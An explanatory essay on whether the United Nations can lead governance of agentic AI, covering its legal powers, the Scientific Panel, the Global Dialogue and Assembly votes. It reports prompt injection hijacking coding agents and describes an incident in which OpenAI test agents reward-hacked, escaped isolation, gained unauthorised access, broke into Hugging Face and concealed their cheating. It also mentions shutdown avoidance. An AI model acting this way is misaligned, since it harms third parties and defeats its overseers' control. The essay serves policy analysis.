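# Can the United Nations lead the governance of agentic AI?

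## Agentic AI, the United Nations and what leading would mean

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal with little human supervision, using tools such as a web browser or computer code. Such systems are called agentic AI. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading AI models that agents run on, but the people who use agents or suffer from their mistakes may live anywhere. The United Nations, with its 193 member states, wants to lead the effort to set limits on this technology. Whether it can depends on its legal powers and, to a large extent, on what "lead" means.

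### From answering to acting

A chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it, but an agent can make that decision and act on it itself. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 scientists, defines an agent as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals, using whatever tools it has. According to the report, agents already browse the web, run code, manage other agents and operate entire computers.

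Suppose a woman in Nairobi wants a guest house in Lisbon for four nights in May, for less than 400 euros. A chatbot suggests some names, and she does the rest herself. With an agent, the language model first turns her request into a plan: look up free dates, search, compare, book, and save the confirmation. The software around the model runs the first step, a query to her calendar, and returns the result to the model, which uses it to generate the next step. The agent opens a browser and reads the listings. The cheapest house is full on the last night, so the agent moves the dates by a day. It enters her name and card details into a form, presses the payment button, finds the confirmation in her inbox and adds the stay to her calendar. Then it sends her a two-line report. Depending on the settings, the agent may have asked her to approve the payment, or it may have done everything after her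 first message without asking.

An agent's mistake takes effect directly, as a wrong booking, a payment or a deleted file, while a chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until someone relies on it. The material an agent reads as it works can also steer it. The Panel cites tests in which attackers hid instructions in documentation and code repositories and tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. That figure is the top of the range and covers only coding agents, but any agent that reads pages written by strangers is vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

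Suppose one of the Lisbon listings contains hidden text instructing agents to reserve every room at a rival guest house. The rival's owner, in Portugal, loses a month of business. The user is in Kenya, the company that developed the agent is in California, and the servers it ran on are in Ireland. Whoever planted the text may be in a fifth country. Kenyan police can question the user, who did nothing wrong. Irish authorities can obtain the server logs and American authorities can reach the developer, but Portuguese authorities have little within their jurisdiction except the victim.

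International law gives the owner of the guest house limited help. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article by writers from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies and civil society, argues that much of international law already applies to agents. A state may not use them to interfere coercively in another state's affairs. Arguably it must also take care that agents developed or deployed on its territory do not harm people abroad. But these duties fall on states, and international law does not bind companies directly. An agent's acts are not directly attributable to a state, and states are usually responsible for foreseeable harms, which may exclude harm from an agent's more unusual actions. The owner therefore depends on some country's domestic law and on other countries' willingness to help.

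### What the UN can decide, and whom it binds

The UN has several organs with very different powers, all of which go back to the United Nations Charter, its founding treaty.

Each member state has one vote in the General Assembly. Most decisions need a simple majority of the members present and voting, but important ones, including those on the budget and recommendations on peace and security, need two thirds. A resolution addressed to member states is only a recommendation, however large the majority. In November 2026, the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial matters, adopted a Russian-drafted resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report. The full Assembly is due to take up the text in December. If it passes, it will not legally bind any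 member state, including those that voted for it.

The Assembly has authority over the UN itself. It approves the budget, divides the costs among members, and can create whatever subsidiary bodies it thinks necessary. It can therefore create and fund an AI institution, but it cannot compel governments or companies to cooperate with that institution.

The Security Council can bind UN members, who have agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions. A decision on anything beyond procedure needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Council determines what counts as a threat to the peace, and nothing in the Charter would stop it from including an AI agent's attack on a power grid, for example. It could then order sanctions, which may include cutting economic relations and means of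 communication. However, the United States and China can each veto any binding measure against themselves or against a company they want to protect. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it imposes sanctions.

The UN's specialised agencies include the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, which deals with education, science and culture. Each is founded on its own intergovernmental agreement and works within the field that the agreement sets out. The UN can recommend that they coordinate, and it can start negotiations among states for a new agency. More than 40 UN bodies took part in the working group behind a white paper on AI governance by the United Nations (2024). They looked to civil aviation, shipping and nuclear energy for lessons on auditing and monitoring, but cautioned that AI is far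 more decentralised than any of these. An AI agent is harder to inspect than a reactor because it is a copy of some software on a rented server, and there may be a million other copies.

A treaty goes further than an Assembly resolution because it creates legal duties, but only for the states that join it. Those states then apply its rules to companies. An American developer would have to obey a treaty on agents if the United States joined it and applied the rules to firms under its jurisdiction. Other countries that joined could also impose the rules on foreign companies that want to sell there, which would be more effective the more a company wanted access to those markets.

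### The UN's path to August 2025

The Secretary-General first proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020. It was created in October 2023, with members serving in a personal capacity, and published its final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the following September. The report's main criticism was that most of the world had no part in the existing arrangements. Seven countries were parties to all seven of the prominent non-UN AI initiatives it sampled, and 118 were parties to none. The sample exaggerates the exclusion somewhat because it includes statements by the G7 and the G20, which most countries cannot join, and the seven countries that were parties to every initiative are the members of the G7. Still, 118 countries are well over half of the UN's membership, and AI agents work as well there as anywhere else.

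The advisory body also argued for global rules because rules that cover only some countries invite a race to the bottom, in which states compete by lowering their standards. In the Lisbon case, the developer could move its servers to a state with lax oversight. This is a good argument against leaving agents to national law alone, but a weaker one for the UN in particular. If the leading models come from two countries, an agreement between those two would cover most of the supply without a UN vote. The case for the UN is stronger when agents do harm, or evidence about them is held, in countries outside such an agreement.

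Based on this diagnosis, the advisory body proposed an independent scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue in which governments would also share serious AI incidents, an exchange for technical standards, a global fund and a small AI office close to the Secretary-General. Governments took up the first two in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024. The UN General Assembly set out the details almost a year later in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

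The resolution created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. They assess existing research and publish a yearly summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and shorter thematic briefs when they see fit. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies and other interested parties discuss cooperation and share experience. Its co-chairs write a summary. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, are also to hold consultations among governments on "common understandings" about priorities, the closest the resolution comes to a negotiation.

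Governments agreed to less than the advisory body had asked for. The Dialogue meets once a year instead of twice, and its listed topics do not include sharing incidents. Both bodies are limited to the non-military domain. They are funded from the UN's existing resources and voluntary contributions, and the Assembly may reconsider their terms in its 2027–28 session. The resolution does not mention agents by name, but it refers to "robust human oversight" of AI systems, which is broad enough to cover them.

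The speed of AI progress is a further difficulty. The Panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks leading agents can complete has doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows roughly three- to eightfold between one Dialogue and the next. The thematic briefs give the scientists a way to keep up, but the diplomats have no equivalent.

### What it would take to lead

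On 15 September 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, held a public discussion of the question. In *Global Guardrails for Agentic AI*, Patrick, Singer and Velasco (2026) asked whether the UN "or anybody else" could provide guardrails, meaning rules and technical safeguards that keep AI systems within agreed limits. They named two obstacles to the UN's ambition: the United States and China are rivals for the technology, and fiercely competing private companies hold most of the capability. They asked what the UN can realistically hope to accomplish. They also considered other candidates: the major powers, the middle powers (states with real diplomatic or economic weight that are neither the United States nor China), governments below the national level such as California's, and the companies themselves.

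Put that way, the question has no single answer, because governing agents involves at least eight kinds of work. The guest house in Lisbon would need all of them.

| Task | What it would involve in the Lisbon case |
|---|---|
| Establishing the facts | Finding out how often agents obey instructions hidden in web pages |
| Agreeing on rules | Deciding whether an agent may make bookings that no person has approved |
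| Bringing in the two leading powers | Having the rule cover American and Chinese agents alike |
| Gaining access to companies' systems | Letting outsiders examine the model and its logs |
| Setting standards | Fixing a common way for agents to identify themselves to websites and record what they do |
| Verifying | Checking that the approval step works, without relying on the developer's word |
| Reporting incidents | Getting the owner's complaint to the authorities in Ireland, Kenya and the United States |
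| Enforcing | Fining the developer, or keeping the product off the market |

An actor that wants to lead any of these needs four things, in varying amounts. One is a mandate, meaning an accepted right to do the job. The UN's mandate is disputed. When the Assembly appointed the members of the Scientific Panel in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2, the American representative called the Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence" (AP, 2026). She added that her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. The vote settles the legal question, since the Assembly may create such bodies as it likes, but it does not make the United States cooperate with the Panel.

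To lead, the UN would also need information about agentic systems, and it starts at a disadvantage. The scientists on the United Nations panel write that only developers can see fully into the systems they have built, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. A body that may only assess existing research lacks the same information.

Leading also requires the participation of those who have the capability to build AI systems. According to the Panel, 91% of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector, so diplomats can meet without the people who decide what an agent may do. There must also be some consequence for breaking a rule, because otherwise only the careful companies will bear the costs of following it. Publicity, the loss of a certificate that customers ask for, or exclusion from a market may be enough, without a Security Council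 sanction.

How much of each condition an actor needs depends on how strongly it intends to lead. The mildest form of leadership is convening, which means bringing the parties together and setting the agenda. That takes a mandate and enough participation to make the meeting worth attending. Coordinating is harder, because it means getting bodies that keep their own powers to use the same definitions, tests and timetables. It also requires good information, since a leader cannot align safety tests it has never seen. Commanding means making binding rules and acting against those who break them, and it requires all four conditions. Within the UN, only the Security Council can command, and it can command only states.

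The UN can lead by convening governments, even if it cannot command them. The advisory body's model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the UN's climate conferences, where scientific reports inform regular talks. The scientists have no authority over governments, yet governments negotiate from their reports. A single institution also doesn't need all three strengths. The UN could convene governments to discuss incident reports while regulators in a few large markets compel companies to file them.

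Establishing the facts requires the least authority over others of the eight tasks, and it is the one the Assembly has already created a body for.

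## Establishing the facts about AI agents

A government has to know how AI agents behave before it can set limits on them. But the Scientific Panel wrote in the United Nations preliminary report of July 2026 that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). The Panel's job is to give all member states the same account of the evidence. Seven months after it was created, it published its first study of a real incident, in which agents being tested by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into another company's systems.

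### How the Panel works

More than 2,600 candidates competed for the 40 seats. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them, AP reported, and Secretary-General António Guterres submitted 40 names to the General Assembly. The United States insisted on a recorded vote. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, regretted this, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

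Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the list, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected to only one member, the Russian regulation expert Andrei Neznamov. The American delegation also complained that the selection had not been transparent. It had a point, because Guterres called the review independent even though all three reviewers belong to the UN. The Panel still includes two Americans and two Chinese members, the most the founding resolution allows from any country.

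The co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. UN officials run the secretariat but do not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings, according to the panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). The July report represents a "broad consensus" among the members, who do not have to endorse every point in it.

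When it released its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) said that the report was preliminary and that the first comprehensive report would follow in 2027. The Panel relies on voluntary contributions for part of its funding. Its scientists have no power to demand data, and companies are not required to answer its questions.

### What the Panel knew in July

There are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", the Panel wrote in its July report, and evidence of actual violations is accumulating. News coverage repeated this statement widely, and UN News (2026) put it first in its list of the Panel's warnings. It means that nobody has a method of building or testing an agent that proves it will stay within its instructions, not that agents usually disobey. Developers shape a model's behaviour through training and then test it.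 An agent that behaved well in a thousand tests may still behave badly in a situation that none of them covered.

The United Nations panel described weaknesses in the tests themselves. A model may have memorised the answers during training. Some models can detect when they are being tested, which the field calls evaluation awareness, and may then perform differently from how they would in use. Agents make both problems worse because they work on long tasks with many tools, so there is far more behaviour to examine. Tests of one agent at a time also cannot detect what happens when many agents interact.

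The Panel found that human review, the usual answer to such doubts, does not automatically improve outcomes, whether it happens at the end of a workflow or at every step. It suggested that people concentrate on tasks that involve high uncertainty, depend heavily on context or ethical judgement, or cannot yet be verified automatically. Nobody has so far turned "human oversight" into a requirement that an inspector could measure.

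Policymakers therefore face what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma: they need evidence to make good decisions, but it may arrive too late to use. In one of the report's examples, agents outperformed human researchers on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, when the tasks took up to two hours, but did less well on eight-hour tasks. The Panel added that models had improved since those results came out, so governments should treat them as a minimum estimate of what agents can do.

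The Panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and points to more realistic tests, methods for examining a model's internal workings, and monitoring after release. These would help, but realistic tests are expensive, and outsiders can examine a closed model's internal workings only if its developer lets them.

A better example of the dilemma was already under way when the report came out on 1 July. According to the Panel's later account, OpenAI's agents were getting around their restrictions at some point between May and July. This was not yet public, so the 40 scientists' assessment of agents did not cover the most important case of the year.

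### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models, tools and datasets. It had no part in the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI was using a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran many agents at once, each in an environment cut off from the internet and the other agents.

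The agents got around both barriers. They used an internal software tool as a message board, although it was not designed for communication between agents. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. They mostly discussed problems they were failing to solve. The hardest 22% of the tasks made up 93% of those discussed, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents also gained unauthorised access to the internet and administrator rights, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. They got credit on the test by cheating and took steps to conceal it, all without a human directing the individual steps.

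OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to one model, which it described in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) as a highly capable research model, for internal use only and comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol. The models involved were operating under reduced safeguards.

Researchers call the underlying fault reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches, and training strengthens whichever ones earn a reward. If the reward measures something slightly different from what the developers want, the model can learn to earn it without doing the job. A booking agent that earned a reward whenever a confirmation email appeared in the inbox might learn to write the email itself. OpenAI's agents were rewarded for solving hacking problems, and they broke into systems outside the test in pursuit of that reward.

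Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face*, Küsters's analysis for the think tank cep, attributes the attack to an attempt to steal the test answers. Fortune describes an attempt to cover up earlier cheating. Both explanations fit reward hacking, but only Fortune's makes concealment the reason for attacking an outside company.

The case drew so much attention because of how far the agents got. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, describes it as the first disclosed and confirmed case of AI models breaking into an outside organisation's systems on their own from start to finish. Earlier evidence of agents violating safety instructions to avoid being shut down had come from the laboratory, where a sceptic could object that the researchers had set up the situation.

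### The Panel's brief of 21 September

The Panel published its analysis about ten weeks after the attack of 11 July, on the eve of the General Assembly's yearly debate among heads of state and government. It released the text as an "advance unedited version" that it may still revise.

The argument starts from a distinction between error and misalignment. An AI system makes an error when it lacks knowledge or misreads a request, and a more competent system will make fewer such mistakes. A misaligned system is capable but consistently pursues a goal that conflicts with what its users intend. Greater competence makes misalignment worse, because the system gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. The passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* present the incident as misalignment, because the agents pursued cheating and concealment,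 which no developer had assigned to them, and escaped their test environment in the process.

Bengio named three conditions that researchers had long expected to lead to loss of control: an AI system has a misaligned goal, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its environment leaves it room to do so. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The Panel defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. People eventually stopped the agents, so this was at most a temporary loss of control. The Panel describes the incident as a warning of one possible route to something worse.

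The scientists infer from the incident and wider research that the way developers now train agents can give them goals that nobody assigned, and that agents may then knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done. They also infer that more capable agents will be better at finding loopholes. Stopping this incident therefore does not guarantee that people will keep control of later systems. The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* adds that a local failure could spread across companies and borders, and that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern.

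The Panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it does not treat that uncertainty as a sign that agents will remain controllable. It reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards, as options for decision-makers, but makes no recommendations.

The publicity was less restrained. The press release said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a reprint of a UN News report, presented the analysis as a call for action. The press release came closest to such a call when it quoted one member, Qinghua Lu, as saying "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The difference between analysis and a call for action matters because the panel's mandate is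 non-prescriptive and its most powerful opponent already accuses the UN of overreach.

### From one incident to agents in general

A single case can prove that something is possible, but estimating how often it happens requires knowing how many comparable runs went well, at OpenAI and elsewhere. The incident also involved an unreleased model with reduced safeguards, working on hacking problems, so it is unclear how much we can learn from it about the agent that books a guest house in Lisbon.

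The misaligned goal carries over best to other agents, because reinforcement learning is a standard way of training them. In its technical report, OpenAI calls reward hacking "a common problem in training and evaluations". The company also wrote there, in a passage quoted by Fortune, that it had patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it had observed, though some could still slip through. This is reassuring only about the hacks that somebody noticed, and these agents were concealing theirs.

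For now, capability generalizes less well to other agents, because an agent on a weaker model could not have done what these agents did. But capabilities are growing quickly, and an internal research model may be a forerunner of next year's product, so this difference offers only temporary protection.

The environment is harder to judge. The travel agent is safer in that it normally runs with its safeguards on, its task has a legitimate solution, and it does not share a message board with a thousand other agents. But it starts with a browser, an inbox and a credit card, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break out of a closed environment to reach the internet.

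The incident therefore supports the claim that current training methods can produce agents that work against their developers' intentions. It provides much less evidence about how likely an everyday agent is to do so, and none about the chance of catastrophe. Bengio replies that this was "not an isolated observation of misaligned goals". That is a fair point, but the general conclusion then rests on the wider research, most of which predates the incident.

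Some critics think the Panel drew the wrong lesson. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the system did what its makers had built it to do. OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate options and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts were the logical route. They say that describing this as a technical mystery about "loss of control" shifts the blame from the company to the model and sidelines legal liability. Küsters likewise argues that the risk comes from the freedom of action granted to the model, not from the model itself.

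The Panel concedes part of this. Its press release says the "immediate lesson" is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, and the brief lists simultaneous failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The Panel and its critics mainly disagree about whether competent security would have been enough. If so, ordinary duties of care would address much of the problem. But if agents keep getting better at finding loopholes, a company could follow today's best practice and still fail. The incident cannot settle this because the security was poor. The critics' interpretation of this summer's events is at least as good as the Panel's, while the Panel's concern about future agents depends on evidence from elsewhere.

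The two readings also overlap. A company that rewards the wrong thing and gets the wrong behaviour has produced a misaligned system, and can be at fault for doing so. The brief does discuss liability, but notes that it raises hard questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one firm to cover.

Tucker and colleagues make a stronger case about language. The brief states that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. Yet it also reports that agents "willingly" risked getting no reward for the good of the group, which the agents called a "sacrifice" in their messages. A model trained on human writing may generate such a word because it is plausible in context. The Panel itself had cautioned in July that a model's written reasoning is useful only if it faithfully reflects what the model is doing. Whether the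 agents' written reasoning is faithful affects claims about their motives, but not the records of which systems they entered.

### Independent of governments, dependent on companies

The Panel based its account of the incident on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on an investigation by METR, a research non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models. METR worked independently of OpenAI, but the agents had run on OpenAI's systems, and the company held the records of what they did there. The scientists could question the interpretation of those records but had no right to ask for more of them.

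Hugging Face could partly check OpenAI's account because it had seen the attack as the victim. Such a check is possible only when there is an outside victim. The agents had also entered OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and if they had stopped there, the public might never have heard about it. Critics also asked why the Panel chose this case. Part of the answer is that the Panel works from published evidence, so it can study only incidents that somebody has made public.

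Guterres has encouraged experts from AI companies and national safety institutes to engage further with the Panel, dpa-AFX reported. No government edits the Panel's findings, but because this engagement is voluntary, companies influence the findings by deciding what information to release.

### Two other ways of assessing the science

The UN modelled its approach on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists also assess published research. Unlike the UN Panel, the IPCC has government delegates approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, which makes the summaries hard for governments to disown later. The process is also slow, with a full assessment cycle taking five to seven years. At the rate of progress the UN Panel cites, the length of software tasks that agents can complete would double at least ten times in six years.

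Line-by-line approval would also have given the American delegation a say over every sentence of the September brief. The UN Panel does not require such approval, so it could publish within weeks of the companies' technical reports in late August. The drawback is that no government has committed itself to the findings. Climate scientists can also measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, while much of the best evidence about agents is on private servers.

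The closer rival is the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which grew out of Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. Bengio chairs it too. Its secretariat is at the UK's AI Security Institute and at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The contributors include Bernhard Schölkopf, who also sits on the UN Panel, and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its November 2025 update appeared before the UN had appointed its scientists. At a February 2026 session on the report, covered in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio said a key emerging risk was agents that run for long periods, hold credentials, use the internet and interact with one another, all of which OpenAI's agents did five months later.

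The UN's advantage is in who takes part. It was not the first to identify the problem, and it has no scientific method that the other report lacks, but the Assembly appointed the 40 members from every region, including countries such as Burkina Faso and Saint Kitts and Nevis that had little part in earlier AI initiatives. A government that distrusts a report with a British secretariat has less reason to dismiss one by scientists it voted to appoint. This matters most for the many states without their own experts.

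The UN can lead in assessing the evidence and explaining it to governments, and has made a creditable start. The September brief was timely and separated what had happened from what might happen, although this distinction was not always clear in the publicity. The UN cannot lead in producing the evidence, which companies are best placed to do, followed by the outside testers they allow in. The Panel could still publish without American recognition, but if a company refused to disclose the next incident, the Panel might have nothing to assess.

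## Getting 193 governments to agree

The Scientific Panel can describe what AI agents do, but it is not allowed to tell governments how to respond. Governments have to write the rules themselves, and at the UN that means agreeing on a text that all 193 members can accept, or at least one that enough of them will vote for. They now have a yearly forum for discussing AI, the Global Dialogue, alongside the General Assembly's usual committees and votes. Neither the Dialogue nor the Assembly has yet produced a rule about agents.

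### From a proposal to a rule

Suppose Portugal, after the guest house incident, wants a worldwide rule that no agent may spend money without its user's approval. Its diplomats could start with the consultations for the Global Dialogue. Before the first session, these ran for six months from January 2026, according to IT-Online. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups could also send in written proposals. At the session, participants who had signed up in advance could speak in a themed discussion. The United Nations expected these discussions to produce "possible priority actions" for the co-chairs to consider when writing their summary.

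If the co-chairs liked the Portuguese idea, they might give it a sentence in their summary. But the summary is their own account of what they heard, and governments do not vote on it. For a recommendation from the UN's members as a whole, Portugal would need a General Assembly resolution. A state or group of states drafts the resolution, usually for one of the Assembly's six main committees, and negotiates the wording. Every member sits on every committee, so governments mostly vote the same way when the draft reaches the full Assembly.

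Resolution 79/325, which created the Panel and the Dialogue, did not go through the committees. Costa Rica and Spain co-facilitated the talks, looking for a text that nobody would oppose. They issued an outline on 28 February 2025, a first draft on 19 March and three revisions by 24 June, according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

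On 17 July Chan Valverde (2025), the Costa Rican ambassador, and her Spanish colleague circulated a fourth revision under a "silence procedure", which treats a text as agreed unless somebody objects before a deadline, in this case 1 p.m. the next day. A government with mild doubts must either object and delay everyone else or let the text through. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August, six months after the outline.

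Even if Portugal got its resolution, the rule on payments would only be a recommendation. It would have to be in a treaty to bind anyone. The Assembly can open treaty talks by majority vote, as it did for cybercrime in December 2019, when it approved a Russian-drafted resolution by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. Western governments had opposed the talks but joined them to influence the text. The Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024, five years after it approved the talks, but the convention takes effect only once 40 states have ratified it.

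### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired it. In the ITU's opening-day release (2026), Secretary-General Guterres said the Dialogue gave every country "a seat at the table" for the first time.

Attendance figures differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, gives around 4,000 participants from more than 170 countries. Both country figures may be right, since a researcher or campaigner can come from a country that sent no delegation. Even the lower figure is impressive, because the UN's advisory body had found that 118 countries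 were in none of the seven AI initiatives it sampled. If 163 governments came to Geneva, they must have included more than 80 of those 118.

Two days was a short time for 163 delegations. At three minutes each, their speeches alone would have taken over eight hours. Participants had also sent in about 1,600 written contributions, according to an announcement in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, the transcript of a plenary session.

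López had told reporters beforehand that the Dialogue should produce tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. But the Assembly had given it no power to adopt rules, instruct companies or open treaty talks, so the main outcome was the co-chairs' summary. The extract in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

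- AI holds great promise for development but has wide social, economic and ethical implications, and countries need the capacity to use it, not just access to it.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Everyone involved must consider human rights, and above all the protection of children, throughout the life cycle of AI.
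- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform" for doing it together.

None of these four points mentions agents or human oversight, though the participants had reason to think about both. The Scientific Panel presented its findings at the Dialogue, according to IISD, a sustainable development think tank. Those findings included the warning that nobody can guarantee that agents will follow instructions. The ITU had announced human oversight as a topic, and Tammsaar had called for "meaningful human oversight". He had also hoped that Geneva would be AI's "San Francisco moment", referring to the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945. Agents also appeared on the programme, in a ten-minute performance with robotics by the composer Gadi Sassoon. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face four days after the meeting closed.

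A list of convergences omits disagreements, and on oversight the disagreements begin with the details. "Human oversight" could mean that a person approves every payment, approves only large ones, or is simply able to stop the agent. A developer that sells convenience will prefer the last option, and the owner of the guest house probably the first. Governments can endorse the phrase without choosing among these options. The details matter even more because the Panel found that human review does not automatically improve outcomes.

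Smaller groups can be more specific. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, advanced economies at France's G7 meetings the same summer made commitments on child safety, including adapting a chatbot's language to its user's age, and discussed sharing information about incidents. The four points from Geneva also single out children but include no comparable measure. France brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into the G7 meetings as partners, but most of the countries that came to Geneva were still left out.

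The second Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027. Its planned consultations on "common understandings" could produce the process's first text agreed by governments themselves.

### The November vote

Until 2026, the Assembly had adopted its main resolutions on civilian AI without a vote. The United States led the first, in March 2024, and China was among its 123 co-sponsors. China led another, on access to AI, that July. The Assembly adopted both by consensus, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*.

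| Date | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | Consensus |
| July 2024 | Chinese-led resolution on access to AI | Consensus |
| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325, creating the Panel and the Dialogue | No vote |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel's members | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions |
| November 2026 | Russian-led draft supporting the Panel and the Dialogue (committee stage) | 79 to 57, with 42 or 47 abstentions |

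A resolution passes by consensus when no government objects strongly enough to ask for a vote, which doesn't mean that every government supports it. The AI resolution, 79/325, passed this way. The next text in the voting record of the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2025), about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, passed on the same day by 114 votes to 1. The United States cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations. The American delegation was therefore willing to vote alone that day, but it let the AI resolution pass. Six months later, it demanded a vote on the Panel's members.

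The Russian draft, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, came before the Second Committee on 24 November 2026. Its title referred to support for the functioning of the Panel and the Dialogue, according to *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), from the Russian news site 72news. Its 13 points affirmed the UN's role in discussing non-military AI and called for respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. Provisions like these would give developers no rules on what an agent may do.

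China, India, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Qatar voted in favour. The United States, the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Switzerland, Norway and Paraguay voted against, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which is based on the UN's press release. The draft passed with 79 votes, 58% of the yes and no votes, but only 41% of the UN's members voted for it.

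Russian reports give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes gives 47. EconoTimes also gives 47 abstentions for a trade resolution in the same report, so it may have repeated one figure by mistake. But with 47 abstentions, 183 countries would have taken part, the same number as in a vote on dust storms that EconoTimes also reported. With 42, the total would be 178. Abstentions do not count towards the majority, so the outcome is the same either way.

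The EU voted this way even though Spain had helped negotiate resolution 79/325, Estonia had co-chaired the Dialogue, and no EU member had voted against appointing the Panel. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected to the way Russia was proceeding. It said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive discussions had taken place. That process is probably the review of the Global Digital Compact, due in the Assembly's 2027–28 session, when governments may also reconsider the terms of both bodies. If the Assembly adopts wording in 2026, its sponsors could cite it in 2027.

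Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The main sponsor's identity probably mattered too. Western governments had seen an earlier Russian resolution on cybercrime pass with 79 votes and lead to treaty negotiations. Nothing known about the AI draft would open treaty talks, but the precedent gives those governments a reason to be wary of even a bland text.

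Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said Western countries were trying to put off important decisions. He said the resolution had won the support of countries that wanted a digital future free from dictation by "a number of states and corporations", according to *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, presented the vote in a similar way.

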